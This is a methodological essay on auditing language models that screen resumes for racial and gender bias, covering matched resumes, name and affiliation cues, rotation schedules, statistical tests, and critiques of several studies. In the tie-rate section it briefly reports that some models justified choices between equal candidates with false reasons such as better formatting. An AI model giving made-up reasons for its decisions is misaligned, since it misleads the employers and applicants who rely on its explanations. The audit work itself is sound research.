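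Other disagreements were about how much a qualification should count. One applicant for a project manager's job at a construction company had an OSHA-10 certificate, which covers construction safety. A human rater gave it a 4, while GPT-4 gave it a 2, treating it as unrelated to the job. The model also credited a candidate with skill in Word and Excel because the candidate had been a project manager for five years, although the resume mentioned neither program. In five cases, the model ignored certifications because the applicant had listed them under another heading.

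Any of these habits could lead a model to score the resumes in a matched set differently. Suppose people rate two accountants equally, one with an extra certificate and the other with slightly better experience. A model that gives a missing certificate the lowest possible score will prefer the first accountant, perhaps every time.

An auditor who matched resumes on human ratings would remove only a small part of the differences in GPT-4's scores. If the relationship is linear, a correlation of 0.57 means that GPT-4's scores for resumes with identical human ratings would still vary about 82% as much as its scores for all resumes. For skills, the figure is about 92%.

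GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, and newer models may agree with people more. On 198 resumes with large disagreements, giving GPT-4 Turbo step-by-step instructions and an example raised the number of exact matches on certifications from 34 to 122, but on work experience only from 65 to 68.

Models also disagree with one another. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models rated the same resumes and reached different final judgments on 39% of them. Resumes that one model rates equally may therefore get different ratings from another, so no single set can be perfectly matched for every model in an audit.

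### Running the model without names

An auditor can find out how a model rates the resumes by running the audit once without names or other cues. If the model scores resumes one at a time, the auditor compares the average scores. If it chooses between candidates, the auditor counts how often it picks each resume.

This matters more for models than for people. People disagree about close candidates, so a half-point difference in quality might split the raters 64 to 36. A model's answers may vary very little, especially at temperature zero, so it can choose the slightly better resume every time. A pair that human raters consider nearly tied could then behave like the 95:5 pair, in which most of the effect of a name disappears.

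Repeating an identical prompt is of little use if the model always gives the same answer, so the auditor should vary something that shouldn't affect the answer. Wilson and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o paraphrase each job description eight times for their tests of embedding models, and the first author checked every version. A test without names that uses eight descriptions, six pairs of resumes and both orders of presentation takes 96 requests per job, or 1,536 for 16 jobs. Each pair then has 16 results per job, enough to detect a resume that always wins.

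If one does, the auditor can replace it with a leftover history from the rating study that people rated about the same. Starting with eight candidates helps here too.

Letting the model choose the matched set, without human raters, would work well for detecting the effect of a name, because the model would rate the resumes nearly equal and a small push could change its choice. But the auditor could then say only that the model rated the candidates as equal. If it had missed a nurse's certificate because it was under the wrong heading, the candidates might not be equally qualified. Each model would also need its own resumes, which would make it hard to compare bias across models.

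An auditor who tests several models is better off giving them all the same human-rated set and reporting how evenly each model divided its choices when the resumes had no names. If those choices were nearly even, a model with a small gap between White and Black names has passed a fairly sensitive test. A small gap means much less if the model chose the same resume almost every time without names.

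## Adding names and other demographic cues without upsetting the match

Matched resumes can stop matching when the auditor adds demographic cues. Suppose two people with equally good work histories apply for a hotel front-desk job. The auditor names one of them Alejandro Lopez and adds that he speaks fluent Spanish. The extra line suggests that Alejandro is Hispanic, but it also means he can talk to more of the hotel's guests. If the model picks him, it may have responded to his ethnicity or to his Spanish.

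Rotation can't fix this because it moves the name and the Spanish language skill together from one work history to the next, so the Hispanic candidate always has the extra skill.

### What cues suggest besides identity

Changing the name on a resume doesn't change the applicant's qualifications, but it can change more than their apparent race and gender. Keita and colleagues cite work by Crabtree and colleagues showing that names also signal education, income and citizenship. A model that scores a resume lower because of the name could therefore be reacting to the social class the name suggests. Using many names keeps one unusual name from producing a gap by itself. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names for each combination of race and gender, and put each name on at most 12 resumes.

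Names are also a weak signal of race. When the same team showed four models only an honorific and a name, the models correctly identified 94% of the Arab names but only 46% of the Black ones. For the other Black names, they mostly answered that they couldn't tell. If a model reacts only to names it can link to a race, an audit that uses names will understate its bias.

Honorifics make a candidate's gender clear when the first name is ambiguous. "Mrs." also indicates that the candidate is married, which "Mr." does not. Keita and colleagues used both "Mrs." and "Ms." and found that the choice significantly changed the gender gap in salary estimates for only one of five models, GPT-3.5, by about $450 to $570. Pronouns indicate gender just as clearly, but some readers may also infer a candidate's age or politics from them.

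Affiliations give a stronger signal of race, but they can also signal qualifications. Holding office in a club is evidence of leadership, and membership in a student society implies that the candidate went to college. Some minority applicants also remove or reword such memberships to avoid discrimination, according to research by Kang and colleagues that Keita and colleagues cite. A resume that names a Black professional society therefore represents only the applicants who choose to mention one.

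| Cue | What else it can suggest | How to limit the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Class, education, citizenship, age | Use many names, similar in everything but race or gender |
| Honorific | Marital status | Use "Ms." for every woman |
| Pronouns | Age or politics | Give them to everyone or to nobody |
| Affiliation | Leadership, college, field of work | Give everyone the same office in a similar organisation |
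| Award | Ability at the job | Give everyone an award of equal prestige |
| Language | A useful skill | Give everyone the same number of languages |

### How Wilson and colleagues signalled race

Wilson and colleagues gave each candidate a name, an office in a student group and a membership in an ethnic association. They chose the names that raters in a dataset by Elder and Hayes most strongly associated with each racial group. They excluded first names that raters associated more with women, so all the candidates appeared to be men.

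Each group had four first names and four surnames. Johnson and Williams were on both the Black and the White lists, so a surname alone often couldn't identify a candidate's race. The team added the affiliations because names are an ambiguous signal. It chose the office at random from president, vice president, treasurer and secretary, and also chose the organisations at random from short lists. Two finished candidates might have looked like this:

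| | Black candidate | White candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Jamal Washington | Todd Miller |
| Student group | Treasurer, Black Student Union | Treasurer, Student Union |
| Ethnic association | Haitian American Heritage Club | English American Heritage Club |

The name of the student group indicated race for Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates but not for White candidates. The researchers worried that a name like "White Student Union" would remind readers of white supremacist movements and lower their opinion of the candidate. They also noted that people in the US often assume someone is White if nothing indicates otherwise.

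That is a good reason, but removing the word also changes the organisation. A student union with no label usually represents every student at a college, while a Black Student Union represents some of them. The treasurer of the unlabelled union probably manages more money, so the White candidates may have had slightly more impressive offices. Some readers may also react badly to a resume that mentions race or ethnicity twice. The study didn't measure either effect, and the two could add up or cancel out.

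The asymmetry can't explain why participants' choices moved towards whichever group the AI favoured, which was the study's main finding. Participants saw the same kinds of resume, including any more impressive student office, with and without AI recommendations. The asymmetry matters more for the finding that people without AI advice had no significant racial preference, because a small advantage for one group's affiliations could have hidden a small preference for the other. A similar asymmetry would be a serious weakness in an audit of a model, where the gap between groups is usually the main result.

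A smaller problem is that some candidates' ethnic associations didn't match their surnames. Every Asian candidate belonged to a Chinese American group, but the surnames were Chen, Kim, Nguyen and Tran. Kim is usually Korean, and Nguyen and Tran are Vietnamese. The White candidates included people with the Irish surname O'Brien in English American clubs. A reader who noticed these mismatches might have found the resumes odd, and this would have happened most often with the Asian candidates.

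The team modelled the student groups on ones at universities, so even applicants for jobs as ushers and housekeepers appeared to have been to college. This isn't a confound, because it was true of every racial group. But the finished resumes contained a qualification that was missing from the work histories people had rated. The team doesn't report having anyone rate the finished resumes.

### Awards that are also qualifications

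In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman and colleagues compared Black and White men and women. Some pairs of equally qualified resumes differed only in names and wording, while in others the researchers added an award or an office in a professional organisation. A Black man applying for a software job might be president of the "Black Men in Computer Science Association", and a White man might chair the "European Computer Science Society".

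The paper describes these additions as irrelevant to a candidate's qualifications, but its appendix says the team designed them to be relevant to the candidate's profession. The appendix is more accurate, since a "Software Engineer Rising Star Award" is evidence that someone is good at software engineering. The candidates remain equally qualified only if the reader gives their awards equal weight.

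Some of the organizations are hard to classify by name. The "European Computer Science Society" could be a professional body for a whole continent. The "European Men's Professional Association", which gives some of the White men their awards, sounds more like the kind of group that Wilson and colleagues wanted to keep off their resumes.

The models could declare a tie, and this table shows how often they instead picked a candidate from each group.

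| Candidate picked | Names only | Award or organisation added |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 12% | 25% |
| Black men | 11% | 24% |
| White women | 11% | 22% |
| White men | 10% | 14% |

The groups fare almost equally when names are the only cue, but White men fare much worse than the others when awards and organisations are added. The clearer cues may have activated a preference that names were too weak to trigger, or the models may have rated the White men's awards lower. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the awards and organisations that made race clearer also changed the candidate's achievements.

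For one of the jobs, a German-speaking business development representative, the gaps between groups were smaller or reversed, and Castleman and colleagues suggest that the language requirement had some effect. The paper's examples of White names include the German surnames Schmitt, Koch, Schaefer and Schroeder. A model could easily have treated such a name, or a European award, as evidence that the candidate spoke German. Auditors need to check their cues against every job description they use, because a cue that is harmless for most jobs can suggest a qualification for one of them.

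### Twelve versions of each resume

The November 2026 study by Keita and colleagues is the clearest demonstration of how much an extra cue can matter. They used twelve versions of each resume, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White. All twelve had the same work history, education and skills.

The versions differed in their names and honorifics, their pronouns, and a clause about affiliations, and sometimes languages, that signalled race or ethnicity. They also used different descriptive phrases depending on the candidate's gender, including an opening adjective, a leadership role and a sentence about what colleagues thought.

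Men and women from the same group had the same affiliation clause, so the clause can't explain a gender gap, though it could easily explain a gap between groups. Hispanic candidates spoke fluent Spanish, and Black candidates belonged to organizations such as the National Society of Black Engineers, even when they were applying for sales assistant jobs.

Five models, most of them already several generations old, estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

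The researchers first tested whether differences among the phrases used for each gender affected the gap. These differences explained at most 0.3% of its variation, but the analysis couldn't detect the effect of switching lists, because each person's opening adjective and colleague sentence always came from the list for their gender.

To measure that, the team took 300 resumes and made four versions of each for Black and White candidates. Two were the originals. In the other two, the researchers put the man's name, honorific and pronouns above the phrases written for women, and the woman's above the phrases written for men. The effect of the name line and the effect of the phrases then add up to the whole gap. For the ordinary recruiter, the male advantage broke down as follows:

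| Model | From name, honorific and pronouns | From descriptive phrases | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | 1.03% | 0.62% |

The name line accounts for 59% of DeepSeek's gap, 36% of Llama's and 32% of Mistral's. In the senior role, it had a detectable effect only for Llama, where it accounts for 54% of the gap. The study's summary figure of a third to three fifths covers only these four of the eight cases, where the effect was detectable, so it overstates the typical share. Across all eight cases, the name line accounts for about 30% of the sum of the percentage gaps.

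The phrases raised the men's salaries in all eight cases, but that doesn't necessarily mean the models preferred masculine language. Only men could be a "board committee chair" or a "senior manager", while only women could be a "team lead" or a "project director". A board committee chair might reasonably expect to earn more than a team lead. Without ratings from people, we don't know whether readers would see the phrases as gendered or the roles as equally senior.

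The template opened every resume with "A", even when the adjective that followed began with a vowel, as in "A assertive". Four of the ten male adjectives begin with a vowel, but only two of the ten female ones do, so this small mistake probably appeared more often in the men's resumes.

An auditor who wants to know the effect of gender should change the name and keep the adjectives the same. If both have to change, the auditor can pair each name with each set of adjectives to measure how much each contributes. Such pairing works less well for affiliations, because the model may react to an unusual combination, such as Todd Miller as president of the Black Student Union.

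### Cues that remain when the name is gone

A base resume may suggest the candidate's background before the auditor adds any demographic cues. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Name* with 620 nameless resumes for professional jobs in Sydney. An earlier study, *Small Changes, Big Impact*, had attributed most of this leakage to the languages that candidates listed, so Chen and Xiao listed only English on every resume.

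One study used 20 base resumes and varied only the additional information section, which covered community work, activities and interests. The details in this section suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, with cues at three levels of strength. The study then asked nine models to infer each candidate's background and allowed them to answer that it was unclear.

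The models identified the intended group 75.7% of the time. Every model was right every time with the strongest cues, but accuracy with the faintest cues ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models.

Strong cues thus hid a large difference between the models, and an auditor who used only those would conclude that all nine were equally good at inferring ethnicity. On real resumes, which often give only faint hints, some models would recognise a candidate's background far more often than others and have more opportunity to discriminate. With faint cues, however, a model may treat two groups alike only because it didn't detect the difference. It is best to test cues of at least two strengths and report how often each model recognised the group.

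A model can recognise a candidate's group without discriminating against it. Chen and Xiao estimated that any shared difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points in the models' resume scores, which ranged from 0 to 100.

In a matched set, leakage means a base resume can conflict with the name an auditor puts on it. If its hobbies and volunteering suggest a Vietnamese background, the resume will seem more natural under some names than others. Auditors can find such cases with little effort by having a model guess the background each base resume suggests.

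### Changing one thing at a time

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe an automated way to add cues in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. A language model first writes base resumes without a name, age or other sign of identity. It then writes variants of each one that are meant to change one demographic trait and keep the skills and experience the same.

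Some of the base candidates are deliberately unsuitable for the job. This is useful because a system could also discriminate by promoting unqualified people from a favoured group, which an audit with only qualified candidates wouldn't detect.

The worked example doesn't follow the rule of changing one trait at a time. The team compares a baseline, which it classes as a young Frenchman who lives nearby, with nine variants that each differ in two to four traits. The variant for an older woman with a disability disturbed the rankings most, moving candidates by an average of 5.33 places out of 100, but nobody can tell whether age, gender or disability was responsible.

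Nine variants would have been enough to do it properly. The method covers gender combined with the origin of the name (four options), age (two), distance from the job (three), languages (three) and disability (two). Changing one of these at a time from the baseline takes

3 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9

variants. Combinations are still worth testing, since a system might treat older women worse than its treatment of women and of older people would suggest. But an auditor needs the single changes first in order to interpret the combinations.

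In eight of the nine variants, the candidate speaks English or Arabic in addition to French. The method treats the extra language as a sign of identity, though many employers would pay more for it.

Yashwant and colleagues do recommend checking that the variants are still equally qualified. They calculate

drift = |*s*(variant) − *s*(base)|

where *s* is the similarity between a resume and the job description. The trouble is that the audit uses the same score to look for bias. If a line about a disability lowers the score by 0.05, the drift is 0.05 and so is the apparent bias. The number would be the same if the generator had accidentally deleted a skill. Comparing the skills and jobs listed in the two resumes would be a better check, because it doesn't depend on the system under test.

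### Checking the finished resumes

An auditor should check whether readers perceive the intended group. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the race or ethnicity of 504 finished candidates. The models recognised at least 98.5% of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates, 48% of the Native American ones and only 8% of the White ones. They had recognised 30% of the White candidates from the name line alone, so the clause meant to signal a White background made that background harder to recognise.

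White and Native American candidates got the lowest salary estimates on average, and they were also the two groups that the models most often failed to identify. The low estimates may have had less to do with those identities than with the lack of a clear minority identity. If people will read the resumes, they should also be asked to identify the candidates' groups, since a model may recognise cues that people miss. The study by Wilson and colleagues used people's ratings of the names, but not of the full resumes.

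The next check is whether a neutral affiliation of equal prestige changes the score. Suppose a model gives a resume 70 points without any affiliation, 72 with an office in a Black Student Union, and 74 with the same office in a Commuter Student Union. The comparison that matters is between the two offices, because the Commuter Student Union is a similar organisation that has nothing to do with race. By that comparison, the Black Student Union affiliation lowers the score by 2 points, even though it seems to raise the score by 2 points compared with the plain resume.

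Chen and Xiao included such a control. They had models choose between a resume with the additional section and the same resume without it, and didn't allow ties. The resume with the section won 64.8% of the time when the section had no ethnic cues, and between 58.8% and 63.4% of the time when it had them. Without the neutral version, the models would have seemed to favour every ethnic group, when they mostly preferred the resume with more text.

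A neutral organisation could also solve the labelling problem that Wilson and colleagues faced. White candidates could hold office in a Commuter Student Union, which would represent part of the student body, as a Black Student Union does, without a label that alarms readers. Raters could first judge whether the two offices seem equally impressive.

The remaining check is to have people rate the completed resumes, using the same kind of equivalence test as for the base resumes. The results need careful interpretation, because raters can now see the cues and may be biased themselves. If they prefer Todd's resume to Jamal's, the reason may be that the student office on Todd's resume is a better credential or that the raters favour White candidates.

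Rating a second set with only the names added helps separate these possibilities. If Todd is ahead by the same amount in both sets, the affiliations probably aren't the cause. If his lead appears only when the affiliations are present, they may be unequal, although they also make race more obvious, which could bring out more bias. Ratings can't fully resolve this, so the safest course is to run the audit once with names alone and once with names plus affiliations, and report the results separately.

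## Running the audit and reading the result

Once the resumes pass these checks, the auditor has four candidates for each job and can start sending them to the model. It is best to write the whole schedule of requests beforehand, because the model's answers can depend on which name is on which resume and on the order of the resumes in the list.

### A schedule for four resumes

Call the four work histories A, B, C and D. Over four rounds, each history gets a name from each group once.

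| Round | History A | History B | History C | History D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
| 2 | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
| 3 | Hispanic | White | Asian | Black |
| 4 | White | Asian | Black | Hispanic |

The auditor sends each round in four orders: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Across these orders, each history appears once in every place and once directly after every other history. The four rounds make 16 requests, and each combination of history, group and place occurs in exactly one of them.

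A particular name might affect the model's response for reasons unrelated to its group, so the auditor repeats the 16 requests with new names from each group. Ten sets of names require 160 requests per job, or 2,560 for 16 jobs.

New names are a better use of requests than exact repeats. Repeating a request shows how stable the model's answers are, but the answers tend to resemble one another. If *m* answers to the same request have a correlation of *r*, they contain about as much information as

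*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.9, ten repeats are worth about 1.1 answers.

The auditor should also add a fifth candidate who plainly can't do the job, such as one whose work history belongs to another occupation. A program that picks one of the five at random will choose this candidate 20% of the time, and a competent model almost never will. The unqualified candidate's name has to rotate as well, or one group will always supply the weakest applicant.

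### Analysing the answers

Each answer is a choice among several candidates. A common statistical model for such choices gives every candidate *i* a total

*v*(*i*) = group(*i*) + history(*i*) + place(*i*)

and sets the chance of choosing candidate *i* to e^*v*(*i*) divided by the sum of e^*v* over everyone in the list. The history term accounts for one resume being better than another, and the place term for position bias. If a White name adds 0.3, as in the earlier examples, and the four candidates are otherwise equal, the White candidate wins 31% of the time instead of 25%.

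A separate term for the job would do nothing, because everyone in a request is applying for the same job. But the name effect can vary in size between jobs, so the auditor should let the group term vary by job. The uncertainty in the average effect then depends largely on how many jobs the audit covers. Treating 2,560 requests about 16 jobs as 2,560 independent observations will make the result look far more certain than it is.

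### What an equal pair reveals

Scoring each resume separately would avoid position bias, but nobody knows the right score. If a model gives Jamal 78 and Todd 80, the auditor can report a two-point gap but can't easily tell whether it would keep anyone from getting an interview. When the model compares an equally qualified pair instead, the auditor knows that it should call a tie or, if it has to choose, pick each group half the time.

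Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, tried both methods on 22 models. The models first chose between pairs of CVs for 700 job descriptions in 70 professions. One CV had a man's name and the other a woman's, and each pair went to the model twice, with the names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 usable decisions, and all 22 favoured women.

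The models then scored the same CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10. Women's average score was only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no single model showed a significant difference.

Coarse scores could explain why a model shows a preference when it chooses between two candidates but not when it scores them separately. If it would rate them 8.1 and 8.0 but can give only whole numbers, both get an 8, while in a forced choice it picks the one it would have rated 8.1. Or seeing a man and a woman side by side might create a preference that separate scoring doesn't. Repeating the scoring with a finer scale would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, an employer who asks a model to choose between finalists can't rely on an audit of separate scores.

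The evidence for the overall preference is strong, though slightly weaker than the paper reports. The paper's test compares the share of women chosen with the share of men chosen as if they came from separate samples. In a forced choice, picking the woman means rejecting the man, so both shares come from the same sample. The correct test statistic is about 24 instead of 34, which is still far larger than chance would plausibly produce.

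### Letting the model call a tie

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* uses equal pairs to measure how often a model correctly declines to choose:

tie rate = equal pairs on which the model calls a tie / all equal pairs

The table gives this rate for software jobs, along with the results for pairs in which one candidate was better qualified.

| Model | Ties on equal pairs | Better candidate chosen on unequal pairs | Ties on unequal pairs |
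|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 94% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 72% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 90% | 90% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75% | 89% | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 80% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37% | 96% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 74% | 12% |

A program that answered "first", "second" or "tie" at random would call a tie 33% of the time, so Llama 3.1 8B did worse than guessing on the equal pairs. Gemma 3 12B did barely better than guessing on them, although it was excellent at finding the stronger candidate when there was one. Some models justified a choice between equal candidates with false reasons, such as claiming that one resume had better formatting when the two formats were similar.

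The tie rate depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, so a rate measured with one prompt reflects that wording as well as the model. Rephrasing the prompt by hand without changing its meaning raised Gemma 3 12B's tie rate from 37% to 89%. It also raised the model's tie rate on unequal pairs from 4% to 31%, which means much of the apparent improvement was a greater tendency to call ties on any pair. A version reworded by a language model lowered Claude Sonnet 4's tie rate from 95% to 72%.

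A low tie rate doesn't mean that a model prefers one group. For nurse practitioner jobs, Llama 3.1 8B chose someone in 72% of the equal pairs with one Black and one White candidate, but it split its choices fairly evenly, choosing the Black candidate in 38% of pairs and the White one in 33% (figures are rounded). GPT-4o-mini declared more ties but chose the Black candidate twice as often as the White one, 42% to 21%.

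The paper also reports that White applicants did better than Black ones for software jobs when ties were possible. That finding is doubtful because the table of results by race has exactly the same software figures as the table by gender for all nine models. At least one set of figures is probably a copying error.

### Forcing a choice

When Castleman and colleagues removed the option of a tie, the models generally chose women more often than men, Black candidates more often than White ones, and White men least often. An unbiased model would have chosen each group in half of its comparisons, and GPT-5 came close to that.

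Claude Sonnet 4 called a tie on 95% of pairs of equally qualified software resumes, but it was among the models that showed clear differences between groups when forced to choose. An audit that allowed ties would therefore be of little use for predicting how it behaves when an employer wants a ranked list. Testing the same pairs with and without ties takes only twice as many requests.

Models forced to choose between candidates also show position bias. In Rozado's experiment, the models chose the first candidate listed 63.5% of the time. Of the 22 models, 21 significantly favoured the first position, and the other favoured the second.

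Being listed first raised a candidate's log-odds of being chosen by about 0.55, and having a woman's name raised them by about 0.28. If Rozado had always listed the man first, women would have won only about 43% of the comparisons, and he would have reported a bias towards men.

Even the labels that replace names can affect the result. To hide gender, Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", and the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time. They were responding to the letter, since the gender difference disappeared when the two labels alternated between men and women. Without that second test, the result could have been mistaken for evidence that hiding gender helps men.

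This was a useful check on the method, because an audit with no demographic cue should find no demographic gap. If it finds one, something else differs between the groups.

### How large a gap chance can produce

Bloomberg's 2024 test, by the reporters Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti, shows why an audit needs to calculate what results chance alone would produce. GPT-4 wrote eight nearly identical resumes for each of four jobs, and the reporters gave the candidates the same educational background, years of experience and last job title. They used 800 names, 100 for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, and randomly assigned one name from each combination to the eight resumes. They shuffled the resumes and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rank the candidates, 1,000 times for each job.

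GPT-3.5 favoured some groups enough to fail benchmarks for job discrimination, according to the extract in FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024). Black women's names came first in only 11% of the model's rankings for a software engineering job.

If names had no effect, each of the eight groups would come first about 125 times in 1,000, or 12.5%. But the counts would vary by chance, and on average the lowest group would come first about 109 times and the highest about 141 times. Chance alone would therefore give the lowest group a share of about 11%. The 0.8 rule of thumb for discrimination is also unreliable here. A completely random program would violate it about two times in three when the lowest of the eight groups is compared with the highest.

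The reporters released their materials as Bloomberg's *2024 openai gpt hiring racial discrimination*, so others could check the numbers. Lerner, in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, did this for the recruiting firm interviewing.io, using a chi-squared test. For each job and model, the test adds up

χ² = Σ (*O* − 125)² / 125

over the eight groups, where *O* is the number of times a group came first. A total above 14.07 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The table shows how often chance would produce differences at least as large as the ones in the data.

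| Job | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | Less than 0.01% | 20% |
| HR specialist | Less than 0.01% | 6% |
| Retail manager | 22% | 67% |
| Software engineer | 47% | 17% |

Elsewhere in the article, the figure for GPT-4 and software engineers is 24% instead of 17%, but neither is significant.

The reanalysis removes some of Bloomberg's findings, including the one about software engineers, but it doesn't refute the investigation. GPT-3.5's results for financial analysts and HR specialists are far beyond what chance would produce. For GPT-4, 1,000 rankings were too few to rule out a modest bias. An audit needs about 3,800 rankings to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 11% for one group chosen in advance. Lerner concedes that a larger sample might show bias.

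Lerner also argues that ChatGPT was less biased than human recruiters, because Black candidates lost 1.5 percentage points in Bloomberg's data and 2.1 points in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues. But the baselines differ. The 1.5-point loss is a 12% fall from 12.5%, whereas the 2.1 points were about 9% of the contact rate for Black applicants. Coming first out of eight is also much harder than getting a call, so the comparison doesn't show which was more biased.

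### Reading small gaps in a large audit

The June 2026 audit by Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs for each of fourteen models, enough to detect very small gaps. Only the 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo, significantly favoured White names, while some later models favoured Black names.

Since only the pairs with different answers affect the gap, the researchers used McNemar's test, which compares the number of pairs where only the White name got a yes, *b*, with the number where only the Black name did, *c*. For GPT-3.5-turbo, these were 953 and 443:

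χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 185.6

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Because each job posting supplied four pairs, the team also calculated the uncertainty with the posting as the unit, and the main conclusions did not change.

Testing fourteen models also makes it more likely that at least one gap will appear significant by chance. The usual correction divides the 5% threshold by 14. After this correction, the gaps in favour of Black names are no longer significant for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, but they remain significant for seven other models.

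The gap in percentage points is also a poor guide to how strongly a model favors one candidate over the other, because it depends both on how often the model gives the two candidates different answers and on which one it prefers when it does.

| Model | Pairs with different answers | Preferred group's share of those pairs | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,396 | 68% (White names) | 2.12 points |
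| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,643 | 60% (Black names) | 3.01 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 547 | 65% (Black names) | 0.67 points |

Gemma-4-31B's gap is small, less than a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's, because its answers for equal candidates seldom differed. When they did differ, Gemma favored one group more heavily than Llama did. Gemma might well show the larger gap in a forced choice between equal candidates, where it couldn't answer yes to both.

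The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the twelve other models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. The authors interpret the change since 2023 as a reversal between generations of models. They may be right, but the audit included only one model from 2023, so it can't show whether GPT-3.5-turbo was typical of models from that year.

### When people make the choice

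Wilson and colleagues used their matched sets to test how AI advice affects people's choices. Each screen showed one unqualified candidate and four qualified ones, two of them White and two from one other racial group. Participants had to choose three candidates, so anyone who chose only qualified ones had to pick two from one group and one from the other. The study measured how often White candidates were the majority of those chosen.

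Participants made their first decision without advice. In the later decisions, a simulated AI recommended candidates from the two groups evenly, with a moderate bias or with a severe bias. The team based the moderate bias on its tests of real embedding models. Under the severe bias, the AI recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other.

| AI advice | Mostly White choices, higher-paid jobs | Mostly White choices, lower-paid jobs |
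|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Even | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only the other group | 9% | 14% |

The moderately biased AI favoured White candidates in about 74% of cases for higher-paid jobs and 77% for lower-paid ones, and participants followed it closely. When the AI was severely biased, they resisted slightly but still chose mostly from the favoured group in 85% to 91% of decisions.

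The 90% in the table is a share of decisions, and it doesn't mean that 90% of the chosen candidates were White. If participants choose two White candidates 90% of the time and only one the other 10% of the time, each White candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and each of the other candidates has a 55% chance.

The evidence that people treat groups evenly without AI advice is weaker. The paper reports that people without advice selected all groups at equal rates, and that their choices did not differ significantly from those of people whose advice favored no group. But it doesn't report a test of whether the 41% selection rate for White candidates in lower-paid jobs differs from 50%. The published coefficients imply a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 48% for that rate, which suggests a modest preference for the non-White candidates. For higher-paid jobs, the interval is about 42% to 56%,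 which includes 50%.

Half of the design varied whether participants took an implicit association test before or after choosing candidates. The test uses reaction times to measure mental associations between race and status. Taking it before choosing appeared to make choices up to 13% less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so this result is more a reason to run another experiment than an established effect.

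The team began with 2,300 decisions by 575 people. It dropped 345 in which the participant chose the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of an error in the even and moderate recommendations shown to the first wave of participants. That left 1,526 decisions by 528 people.

Including an unqualified candidate screened out many careless answers, but not all of them. Someone picking three of five candidates at random would avoid the unqualified one 40% of the time. If all 345 bad decisions came from random picking, about 230 other random decisions would have passed the check, or 12% of the decisions that remained at that stage. Random decisions pull every percentage in the table towards 50%, so attentive participants may have followed the biased advice even more closely than the table shows.

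### Why even results don't prove the resumes equal

An even split of choices between racial groups doesn't confirm that the resumes matched, because rotation would produce the same split from badly matched resumes.

Suppose a model ignores names but strongly prefers history A. In 160 requests following the schedule above, A wins 120 times, B 24 times, C 12 times and D 4 times. Each group has each history in 40 of the requests, so each group wins 30 times with A, 6 times with B, 3 times with C and once with D. All four groups total 40 wins, even though the resumes are far from equal.

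The auditor can find this by counting the same answers by history instead of by group. If the histories are well matched, each wins about 40 times. If one wins 120 times, few decisions were close, and the even result is weak evidence that the model is fair.

A term for each resume would have given Wilson and colleagues a similar check. Their appendix mentions one, but it is missing from both the formula and the published output, which lists random effects only for the 528 participants and the 16 jobs.

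The effect for jobs can't replace the missing one. Its estimated variance was 0.00, meaning that decisions favored White candidates no more for one job than for another, after adjusting for the experimental conditions. If names rotated evenly, this would be true even if every set contained one outstanding resume, because White candidates would have that resume half the time.

Every decision involves all four resumes, so the missing term has to represent which two had White names. There are six possible pairs for each job, and a random effect for each pair would show whether some pairs produced more White majorities than others. Leaving the term out probably didn't create the main result, because the shift from 9% to 90% is far too large and follows the advice. But without the term, the analysis can't support the claim that the candidates were equally qualified.

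### Models that can't tell candidates apart

A program that chose candidates by coin flip would treat every group equally but be useless for hiring. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) uses the term "illusion of neutrality" for cases where a model appears fair because it barely distinguishes between candidates. The study tested for this by submitting resumes for the wrong jobs.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* uses three resumes without names: one for a finance director's job, one for a human-resources manager's and one for a senior post in fraud prevention. Thirteen versions of free AI products scored each resume for its own job and for the other two. These are two models' scores for the human-resources job:

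| Resume | ChatGPT-fast | Grok-fast |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 83 | 92 |
| Fraud prevention | 61 | 92 |
| Finance | 24 | 89 |

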